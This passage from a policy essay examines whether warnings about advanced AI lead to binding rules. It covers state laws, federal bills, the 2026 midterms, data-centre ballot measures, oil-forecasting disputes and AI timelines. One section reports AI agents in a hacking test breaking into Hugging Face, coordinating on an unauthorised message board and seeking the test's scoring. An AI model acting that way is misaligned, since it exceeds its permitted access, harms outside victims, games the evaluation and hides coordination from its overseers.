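Newsom signed a new bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law turned something like the promise companies made in Seoul into an enforceable duty. Both men presented it as building on the academics' report, and it is the best example so far of a careful expert assessment leading to a binding rule on advanced AI. It is only a partial success for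 those who wanted such rules, because the legislature had been ready to pass a stronger law a year earlier.

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. She presented it as a common standard with California while the federal government lagged behind. Illinois has also legislated on AI since the SB 1047 veto, including an August 2025 law that bars chatbots from acting as therapists. The concern behind that law was harm to patients.

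The European Union's AI Act is binding too, though the EU has postponed parts of it. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before any of these warnings, and legislators wrote most of its requirements for general-purpose models after seeing what ChatGPT could do.

### *AI 2027* reaches the vice president

*AI 2027* is a much clearer test than the letters because it gives many dates. In the April 2025 version, AI systems program better than the best human engineers in early 2027, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, arrives by the end of that year.

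Seven weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read it and was worried about the kinds of things it described. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if the danger became clear. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

The forecast had reached a powerful official who took it seriously enough to discuss it in public, but he had no course of action that he considered safe. In July 2025 the administration published its AI plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan funded some work that the forecasters would have welcomed, such as evaluations of national security risks and research on controlling AI systems, but nobody has shown that *AI 2027* led to its inclusion.

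### The agents of July 2026 and the month of promises

Between 11 and 13 July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability. METR, which investigated afterwards, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been using an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to find out how the test was scored. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

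Until then, AI escaping its developers' control had mostly been a prediction, but politicians could now point to a real incident with a named victim. Axios reported in September that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach.

The companies' leaders also changed their tone. Two texts in 2026 were about the pace of development, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei wrote in the essay, published on 12 September, that AI systems across the industry had begun to help build their successors. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic voluntarily committed to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, also voluntarily.

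Trump refused to slow AI development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes his speech to the United Nations that month, in which he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever won superintelligence would win. He and his officials had already put much of this position in writing. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Executive Order 14409 rejects overly burdensome regulation and rules out compulsory licensing of new models before release, though it includes measures on national security risks. Such an order directs federal agencies but creates no general safety duty for AI companies.

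A week after the speech, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and focused largely on safety assessments by internal and external auditors, an approach Trump called "self-policing". The accord left open the possibility of later regulation.

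A few days before the accord, after Xi Jinping's state visit, the United States announced a channel to China for AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios and Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. Neither government gave up anything it was doing, so for now this counts as a statement, though it does change official planning. The United States described the channel as being for incidents, so the summer's events are a more likely cause than any forecast.

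### What lawmakers cite in their bills

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, wrote the bill that went furthest in acting on the warnings. Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligence. Nobody could train or modify an advanced system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules.

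The Standard reports that the House bill generally covers models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, and that some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Neither bill had left committee at the time of the report.

Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders acknowledged they were losing control, it was irresponsible to let them build more advanced products. He compared the possible harm to Chernobyl or a pandemic. In ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), he asks whether people want a system that is smarter than they are and could act independently of human control. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, and one of them thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Neither Sanders nor Casar gives a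 year in either report. They relied on expert warnings about the danger, not on expert estimates of when it would arrive.

Other bills address breaches by AI agents like those in July. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview by an American law firm, links the expected attention to cybersecurity to these recent breaches. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed making the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to remain technically able to shut down their systems. Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write security standards for organisations that use agents.

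Some of the ideas in this legislation predate the attack on Hugging Face. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026, a month before the attack, and it already included incident reporting, independent audits and a power for the commerce secretary to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. California had required incident reports since January, and SB 1047 had included a shutdown ability in 2024. The incidents seem to have brought old proposals new sponsors and strengthened the case for them. After the incidents, Lori Trahan, a Democrat working on the FRONTIER Act, began rewriting it to expand incident reporting and to require audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

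Much federal activity had little to do with forecasts or rogue agents. According to AP, the legislative framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 covered protecting children, limiting electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and teaching people to use AI. The firmest federal action of the autumn concerned China. After a spying scandal at the chip company Nvidia, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. Members of both parties also wanted to attach export restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues.

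### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. By the start of December, Lau and colleagues put the Democratic lead at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans, bringing their total to 30.

Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. AI campaigners have emphasised this figure, but the question combined two subjects, so a voter whose electricity bill had doubled and a voter who feared human extinction would have given the same answer. Voters could also name any number of major factors. Trish (2026), in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*, advises caution with exit polls in general and adds that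 about two thirds of the 56% were Democrats, many of whom would presumably have voted for their party anyway.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. In a separate analysis of its exit polls, CBS News (2026) attributes the Democratic majorities mainly to the economy and disapproval of Trump, so they are not a mandate to act on any AI timeline. AI may still have decided some close races, and in Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat a sitting senator whom he had called "the face of data centers".

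### Counting the ballot measures

Local voters also decided ballot measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI. Published counts range from "nearly 40" to 47, mostly because people have counted different things.

On 3 November alone, voters in 10 states decided 41 data centre measures and favoured limits or new requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), published after officials had counted all 41. Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) gives the same total. McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026), written for the election site Ballotpedia, covers the whole year up to 13 November and reports that 46 of the 47 limited development and one favoured it. The two counts agree if six of the 47 were decided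 before election day. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, had approved one by early April.

The other common total, 45, comes from Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker that includes advisory questions, zoning referendums and agreements with developers. These broader criteria probably explain the four extra measures. Reporters have also confused the number of questions with the number of places. According to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*, the state had 21 questions in 18 communities because the city of Wilmington asked about four plots of land separately. The best figures are therefore 40 out of 41 on election day and 46 out of 47 for the year to mid-November. Four more measures were due in December, in Arkansas, Maine and North Dakota.

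The exception in November was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where a data centre was already under way. Local leaders persuaded voters that a requirement for extra public hearings would cost the town revenue. Elsewhere the margins averaged 49 percentage points by Trish's count, and they were as wide in Republican towns as in Democratic ones.

Most measures of this sort are binding, unlike nearly everything Congress had done about AI. Many cap a data centre's electricity demand at 25 megawatts, which allows ordinary facilities but excludes the enormous ones built for AI. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres and removed three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta. Ohio already had 125 local moratoriums before the vote (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*).

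Ohioans who opposed data centres cited electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an organiser in northern Florida who said utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Angela Huffman, a farmer who campaigned for the data centre ban in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, said she had no objection to AI in general, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

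Unease about AI played some part in opposition to data centres. CBS News found that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that these voters opposed a data centre in their community. Those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Forecasters may have helped to spread this view of AI's pace, but people can also hold it because of what AI has already done to their jobs or their children's homework.

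The measures have barely slowed the industry. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into use by 2027. State law often protects projects that already have permits, and a company turned away by one town can look for another. Maine's legislature passed a pause on construction until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

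### How far the record supports the claim

The table sorts the main responses by type and by the reasons officials or voters gave for them.

| Date | Response | Type | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Binding rule, revoked January 2025 | Fakes, fraud, security |
| November 2023 | Bletchley declaration | Statement | Misuse and loss of control |
| November 2023 | UK AI Safety Institute | New public body | Expert warnings, including the extinction statement |
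| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Voluntary commitment | Severe risks from advanced models |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Binding rule | Expert report on catastrophic risk |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Binding rule from 2027 | Federal inaction, California's example |
| September 2026 | Sanders-Casar bill | Bill introduced | Loss of control, industry leaders' warnings |
| September 2026 | US-China dialogue | Statement | AI incidents |
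| September 2026 | White House accord | Voluntary commitment | Self-policing instead of regulation |
| November 2026 | Interim rule on rented chips | Binding rule | Chinese access to computing power |
| November 2026 | 40 local measures on data centres | Mostly binding rules | Electricity bills, noise, water |

Warnings about AI have changed some policy. They helped to create the British institute, and an expert report shaped California's law, which New York then followed. These changes came within about two and a half years of the first letter, less time than American school districts took to give up a drug programme that didn't work.

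The narrower claim, that forecasts of dates don't lead to binding rules, fits the record better. No response in the table rests publicly on a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. But the evidence is thin, because few of the prominent warnings included a date. *AI 2027* did, but one ignored scenario can't show how officials treat dated forecasts in general. Officials may also leave out their real reasons. A legislator who privately expects AGI by 2030 has good reason to cite the Hugging Face incident instead, since nobody can dispute that it happened.

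The attack had produced little binding law by December 2026. Federal politicians had responded with bills, inquiries and a new House caucus on AI safety, which Lau and colleagues say will advise Congress when AI systems malfunction. Five months is too short to expect an act of Congress, and AP found no consensus on what one should contain. Democrats and Republicans had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state laws, and any bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

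So far, the complaint that warnings are ignored best fits the United States government, which had a binding reporting rule for advanced AI models in 2023 but no comparable rule in 2026. Over the same period, American voters imposed dozens of binding limits on the industry's data centres, most of them for reasons that would apply equally to other large industrial plants.

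## Disagreement among experts

When Rishi Sunak told the British public in October 2023 not to lose sleep over extinction from AI, he could cite experts who thought it would never happen. Any minister who would rather wait can do the same, because well-qualified people disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The minister may be sincere, since someone without training in the subject has no direct way to tell which expert is right.

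In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five things a layperson can use to judge which expert to trust: the arguments each expert gives, how many others agree, their qualifications, their interests and their track records. Qualifications help little with AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, while LeCun called such fears preposterous. The number of experts who agree is not much more useful, because experts who have all read the same two forecasts have not formed their opinions independently.

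Experts may disagree because they have different data, apply different methods to the same data, or use the same word to mean different things. A government can pay for better data, test rival methods on past cases, or insist on a common definition, but it has to know the cause of the disagreement to choose the right response.

Oil forecasters disagreed in all these ways. Their data were poor because the main exporters kept reserve figures to themselves, and their definitions caused almost as much trouble. *Comparison of global oil supply forecasts* (Bentley, Miller and colleagues, 2009), one of the technical reports behind the British review, attributes much of the disagreement to the meaning of "reserves". Proved reserves are the oil a company is nearly certain to recover, often put at a 90% chance. For proved plus probable reserves, the chance is closer to 50%.

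Suppose a company finds an oil field in 1970 and declares 100 million barrels proved, although its geologists expect 200 million. By 1990 it has drilled enough wells to be sure of the larger figure. An economist who tracks proved reserves year by year records 100 million barrels of additional oil since 1970. A geologist who dates the whole 200 million to 1970 records none. If both do this for every field in the world, the economist may find that reserves are keeping up with consumption while the geologist finds that discoveries have dwindled for decades, even though both have done the arithmetic correctly.

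### Hubbert and McKelvey

The best-known dispute of this kind was between M. King Hubbert, who forecast in 1956 that American oil production would peak in about 1970, and Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey. Hubbert joined the Survey in 1964, so the government employed both men for years.

Oil forecasters began from very different estimates of how much the United States would eventually produce. Hubbert's 1956 forecast assumed 150 to 200 billion barrels, figures he had taken from other people. According to *M. King Hubbert and His Contemporaries*, a geology conference abstract, some of the industry's early estimates were just polls of its geologists. Hubbert later developed his own statistical methods and documented them better than most of his rivals documented theirs.

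A. D. Zapp, who produced the Survey's figure of 590 billion barrels, assumed that each foot of exploratory drilling would keep finding about as much oil as it had in the past. Hubbert plotted discoveries against footage and found that the yield per foot had fallen steeply. The two men disagreed about method, since they had much the same drilling records.

McKelvey thought even 590 billion barrels was too low. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* cites a 1962 letter in which he objected to Zapp's assumption that companies would extract only half of the oil underground. He considered 75 to 85% reasonable, which implies a total of 885 to 1,000 billion barrels. Changing that assumption alone added 300 to 400 billion barrels, more than the total Hubbert expected the country to produce.

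In the 1960s, the U.S. Geological Survey estimated that there was enough oil "to meet projected consumption through and beyond" the end of the century, according to *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* (2014), so an official who wanted to do nothing could rely on the government's own geologists. Few people outside the industry took much interest anyway. Resources for the Future's *Oil and Gas Resources* says that until the Arab embargo of 1973, it was easy to dismiss the worries as the noise oil companies make when they want help from Congress.

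The experts still disagreed, but production had peaked in 1970, as Hubbert had predicted, and that seemed to settle the question. Jimmy Carter's administration took his side. In April 1977 Carter told Americans that their oil and gas were "simply running out". The administration then pressed McKelvey, by now the Survey's director, to resign, which the journal *Science* described as "tantamount to a firing". *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy* reports that officials also used Hubbert's forecasts as grounds for refusing subsidies to companies exploring for oil at home.

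Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, argues that they chose wrongly. By 2021, thanks to shale, the United States had produced 239 billion barrels, more than Hubbert's upper figure of 200 billion. Deming is hostile to Hubbert and devotes several pages to his youthful enthusiasm for government by engineers, which has no bearing on how much oil there was. Production so far is also much closer to Hubbert's 200 billion than to the rival estimate of 590 billion, although American wells are still producing. An official in 1965 would have done better to listen to Hubbert when planning for the 1980s, but to McKelvey when planning for 2020.

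US oil production peaked in 1970, but even the peak did not settle what had caused it. Oil & Gas Journal's *Fixed View Of Resource Limits Creates Undue Pessimism* asks whether American fields were being depleted or whether cheap foreign oil had displaced their output. The second explanation looks weak, because the United States limited imports by quota until 1973, and output did not regain its peak when prices then rose sharply. But someone determined to believe it could keep doing so for decades.

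### Geologists and economists

McKelvey was a geologist who thought like an economist. Priest (2014), in *Hubbert's peak*, traces this outlook to the mid-twentieth century, when economists came to control the definition of a "natural resource". They defined it as whatever people could profitably extract, a quantity that grows as prices rise and techniques improve, while many geologists continued to think of a fixed stock.

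Hubbert had met the same idea at a United Nations conference in 1949, where another geologist, A. I. Levorsen, said that an undiscovered oil pool exists only as an idea in a geologist's mind. Hubbert called this metaphysical and replied that nobody's opinions affect how much oil there is. He was right about the oil in the rock, but how much of it people can extract depends a great deal on their ideas. For example, according to *Peak Oil Will Get Us First Anyway*, a chapter from *The Citizen's Guide to Climate Success*, BP raised its estimate of Canada's oil from 40 billion barrels in 1990 to 180 billion in 2000, mainly because it began to count the oil sands, which geologists had known about all along.

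The word "demand" caused similar confusion. Hirsch and colleagues wrote that after the peak, production would no longer satisfy demand. Econbrowser's *Limitations of the Hirsch report on peak oil* objects that this can't happen, because the price rises until the amount people want to buy equals the amount on sale. By "demand", engineers usually mean the amount people would use at something like today's price. To an economist, the market still balances if petrol becomes so expensive that half the motorists stop driving. A minister needs to know how high the price would go and who would stop driving, but can't learn this from either definition.

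### Whether more research helps

Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, argued in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that commissioning more research to settle a dispute among experts often prolongs it. Nature is complicated enough for several disciplines to study the same problem competently and produce different, equally valid facts, which Sarewitz called an excess of objectivity. Each side in a political fight picks the facts that suit it, and new research gives both sides more to pick from.

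In the debate over genetically modified crops, molecular biologists tended to see genetic modification as a precise technique, while ecologists tended to see it as a disturbance to a complex system. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site for America's nuclear waste, years of study made scientists less certain about how fast water moved through the rock. Sarewitz thought that politicians should argue openly about values first, and that science becomes more useful once they have decided what they want.

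Climate research offers some support. In 1979 a panel of American scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, gave the same range in 2013. It narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021, so anyone waiting for a precise figure would have waited more than forty years.

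A systematic review partly answers Sarewitz's argument, because it limits how freely people can pick studies that support their position. The British oil review covered more than 500 studies. Bentley and colleagues compared fourteen forecasts, of which nine showed production peaking before 2030 and five did not. They traced the difference mainly to assumptions about how much conventional oil would be recovered and how fast production would fall after the peak. Many who forecast no peak before 2030 had assumed a steep fall without stating it.

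This let a minister ask whether a steep fall later on was plausible, a narrower question than which of two camps to believe, though it didn't settle who was right. The review was also fair to the forecasters, and the creators of thirteen of the fourteen models approved the descriptions of their work.

Even people working on the same review, with the same evidence, described the risk differently. In a technical report, Bentley and colleagues called a peak before 2020 "probable", which normally means more likely than not. Sorrell and colleagues wrote of a significant risk in the main report. The technical report also carries a notice that nobody had yet reviewed and approved it. A review can show which assumption divides two forecasts, but Sarewitz is right that it can't settle how much a country should pay to insure against the worse one.

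### Current AI forecasts

Nobody has reduced the main AI forecasts to two assumptions in this way, and the forecasts differ in what they predict as well as when. AI Impacts, a research group in California, ran the survey with the 69-year gap, questioning 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. It asked them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when machines could do the same for every occupation (the full automation of labour). Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, also has two questions. One is about a "weakly general" system, which has to pass tests such as holding a convincing conversation and learning an old video game. The other sets a stricter standard, under which the system must also assemble a model car.

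The AI Futures Project estimates that progress so far has been 70 to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. If that pace continues, superintelligence would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. These dates are a simple extrapolation from the group's grading, not its official forecast.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under Bengio with advisers nominated by some 30 countries, gives no date for AGI. It describes outcomes for 2030 ranging from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration if AI begins to speed up AI research, but doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

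| Forecast | What has to arrive | Date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists, on a demanding definition | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% likely) |
| AI Futures Project, from the pace of *AI 2027* | Superintelligence | 2028 to early 2029 | Nobody slows development |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None stated |
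| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including some robotics | October 2032 | None stated |
| AI Impacts survey, late 2023 | Machines better at every task | Median 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts survey, late 2023 | Machines better at every occupation | Median 2116 | No major disruption to science |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | General progress in capabilities | Plateau to acceleration by 2030 | No probabilities given |

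An official who found only the stricter Metaculus question and the survey's last answer would see 2032 and 2116, a gap of 84 years. Differences within the survey account for 69 of those years, since its respondents' median falls from 2116 to 2047 when the question is about tasks instead of occupations. The other 15 years come from all the other differences, including who answered, when they answered, and what definitions were used. Sarma and colleagues note that changing the framing can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, so wording might explain much of the remainder too.

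The 69-year gap is hard to defend as a real difference in when the two events would happen. Sarma and colleagues treat full automation as requiring economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Because occupations consist of tasks, full automation should become feasible soon after machines can do every task better and more cheaply. The survey put the questions about tasks and occupations to different groups of researchers, who probably pictured different things.

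Comparing medians also overstates the disagreement for somebody deciding whether to prepare. The researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 10% chance that all labour would be automated by 2037. Those dates are ten years apart, while the median dates are 69 years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives AGI roughly a one in five chance by 2039. So nearly all these forecasters think there is a serious chance of very capable AI before 2040. If a precaution takes ten years to put in place and is worth having at a 10% risk, they have no practical disagreement about when to start.

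The forecasts have also moved in the same direction. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues find the shift more convincing because several independent methods show it, but forecasters read each other's work, so the methods may be less independent than they look.

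Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions, so wording does not explain all of the disagreement. They suggest that governments prepare options for AGI without first agreeing on the odds, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan.

### What the September 2026 paper agreed on

In September 2026, researchers from companies and universities tried to set out what they could agree on. Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), considers whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, the OpenAI scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and academics in philosophy, economics and law.

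They agree that AI is rapidly taking over the work of building AI, that governments should expect much more of this within a few years, and that full automation in that time is a serious possibility. They also agree that an intelligence explosion is possible, though they don't say how likely, and that governments should prepare for one now.

The only date they give is mid-2028, when they think AI may be able to complete months-long research projects. They get this date by extending METR's time horizons at the recent rate of one doubling about every three months. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, the growth they expect between September 2026 and mid-2028 would take until late 2030.

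The largest open question is whether AI systems get better at finding new ideas faster than those ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues model the growth of software quality, *A*, as d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup>*E*<sup>λ</sup>, where *E* is the amount of research labour. A higher β means new ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a higher λ means extra researchers contribute more. They assume that once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because better software amounts to more researchers or more capable ones. Progress then accelerates if λ/β, which they call *r*, is above 1, and slows if it is below 1.

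Historical data from three fields of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as it was at the start.

But for two of the three fields, the 90% interval for *r* extends below 1. If *r* is 0.727, the bottom of one of those intervals, and β is unchanged, each doubling takes 21% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings take about eight years. Two people who expect outcomes that far apart could therefore both sign the paper.

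The calculation also leaves out other obstacles. An explosion driven by software may be impossible if useful experiments need ever more computing power, and the evidence on that is mixed. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace after 2028. AI can generate its own training data in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but perhaps not in biology. No one has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

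AI companies hold much of the evidence that would settle these questions, just as oil-exporting states held the best evidence on their reserves. Chan and colleagues therefore want policymakers to consider making companies report how much of their research AI does and how they divide spending between staff and computing. Experts could sensibly agree on this while disagreeing about the rest. Chan and colleagues are more tentative about slowing development, and list options for governments to weigh, including limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period.

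### Would agreement be enough?

If disagreement among experts were the main obstacle to policy change, a strong consensus should lead to action. Psychologists have tested part of this idea by telling people that climate scientists agree.

Van der Linden and colleagues published an influential experiment with about 1,100 Americans in 2015. Some participants read that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening, and their estimates of scientific agreement rose substantially. Van der Linden and colleagues called perceived agreement a gateway belief, because people who perceive more agreement become somewhat more convinced and worried, and more worried people support action more. The message's effect on support for action is therefore indirect. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, reanalysed the data in 2017 and found no significant difference in support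 between people who had read the message and those who had not.

A larger experiment in 2024, by Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, including van der Linden, tested the message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. It shifted what they thought scientists believed by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 68th percentile of those who had not read it. It shifted their own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move that person to about the 52nd to 54th percentile. It had no direct effect on support for public action. A second version, which added that most climate scientists consider the situation a crisis, worked no better.

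These were single short messages to members of the public, many of whom had heard them before. Officials may respond more to hearing the same thing for years from advisers they trust. But the results suggest that people can learn what experts think without changing what they want the government to do.

Climate policy also suggests that expert agreement is not enough to secure a strong response. Governments received the IPCC's first assessment in 1990 and signed a climate treaty in 1992, and later surveys of the research found agreement of 97% or more that people are causing the warming. Yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60% between 1990 and 2024. They would probably have risen further without the carbon prices, efficiency standards and renewable energy subsidies that many countries introduced, so the consensus had some effect. Deliberately created doubt slowed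 the response, but so did the cost of replacing power stations and cars, which countries would have faced even if nobody had disputed the science.

Governments have also acted while experts still disagreed. Carter adopted Hubbert's view even though the head of his own Geological Survey rejected it. California based SB 53 on a report whose authors were undecided about the most extreme risks. The law's requirements are useful even if the most alarming forecasts are wrong.

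## How existing investments, rules and routines slow a response

Even if a minister believes a warning, acting on it means changing investments, rules or routines that usually work well enough for the people who own, run or depend on them. These people can resist change without being stupid or acting in bad faith. Resistance builds first in companies, then in the industries around them, and finally in government.

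### How an early choice becomes hard to reverse

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) illustrates path dependence with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the share of red balls rises from a half to two thirds. Once the urn holds 100 balls, another draw changes the share by less than one percentage point. The proportions settle at a level that nobody could have predicted and that depends largely on luck in the first few draws. Pierson reserves the term "path dependence" for processes like this one, in which each step makes another step in the same direction more likely.

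Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, uses the car to show how a technology becomes locked in. In 1885 the petrol engine looked less promising than steam or electricity because it was noisy, complicated and dangerous. But petrol was a cheap by-product of making kerosene, steam cars lost a source of water when horse troughs closed, and an 1895 race led the manufacturer Ransom Olds to switch to petrol. Mass production then spread the cost of factories over more cars, and engineers learned to build better cars. Every new road and filling station made a petrol car more useful, and buyers and investors backed the engine they expected to win.

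Other institutions grew up around the car. Technical schools trained mechanics, engineers founded a professional society, and car workers formed a union. Motorists' clubs and the makers of cement, rubber and paving bricks lobbied for roads, which the government built. Anyone who wanted to replace the petrol engine had to persuade all these groups to change at about the same time. Hirsch's 20-year lead time was largely an estimate of how long it would take to replace the existing machines.

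Pierson thinks it is misleading to call such investments sunk costs, as people often do. To an economist, a sunk cost is money that nobody can recover, so it should not affect a decision. A company that has spent $10 billion on a worthless plant should abandon it. But most plants aren't worthless, and the owner of one that still earns money has a good reason to keep it running and to oppose a law that would close it.

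Pierson argues that these effects are stronger in politics than in business, where a better product can drive out a bad one. The Department of Energy, for example, has no competitor that could replace it. Voters find it hard to tell which policy caused which result, politicians may leave office before a slow policy produces benefits, and most political institutions have procedures that make existing rules hard to change.

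The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that lock-in matters much in markets. They argued that if a technology will be more profitable in the long run, investors have a reason to finance it now, so an economy rarely stays avoidably stuck with an inferior one. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better regulator or raise venture capital to build one. His reply is convincing about government, but it doesn't settle how much lock-in explains why the petrol engine has lasted, since the engine's own merits may be the reason.

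Lock-in can also be overused as an explanation, since any policy that fails to change looks locked in afterwards. *Unlocking lock in and path dependency* (Goldstein et al., 2022) finds that researchers have applied the idea less successfully outside infrastructure. To show that routines hold policy back, researchers have to measure what officials do when the evidence is good and the change is cheap.

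### Officials who had the evidence

Between 2015 and 2019 the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services, helped 30 American cities run 73 randomised trials. In one, a city sent some people its usual letter about an unpaid traffic fine and others a simpler version, then counted who paid. For *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos contacted every department involved two to six years later to find out whether it had kept using the new version.

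Cities tested new versions of their messages in 73 trials, and the results were easier to act on than most evidence. City staff had helped write the messages, any legal or political objections had come up before the trial, and changing a letter costs almost nothing. On average, the new versions raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from about 15% to 17%. Yet the cities adopted a new version after only 20 of the trials, or 27%.

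The results of the trials made little difference to whether cities adopted the new version. They adopted it after 30% of the trials that found a statistically significant improvement, and after 25% of those in which it seemed to do harm. Adoption did rise with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but with so few trials this could be chance.

Whether the city had already been sending a similar message mattered far more. In 21 trials, the team had modified an existing letter or email, and the cities adopted the new version in 14 (67%). In the other 52, the city had sent nothing similar before the trial, and it kept using the new message in only six (12%). The gap was 55 percentage points, but the academics and specialists in such trials whom DellaVigna and colleagues had asked to predict it expected 11.

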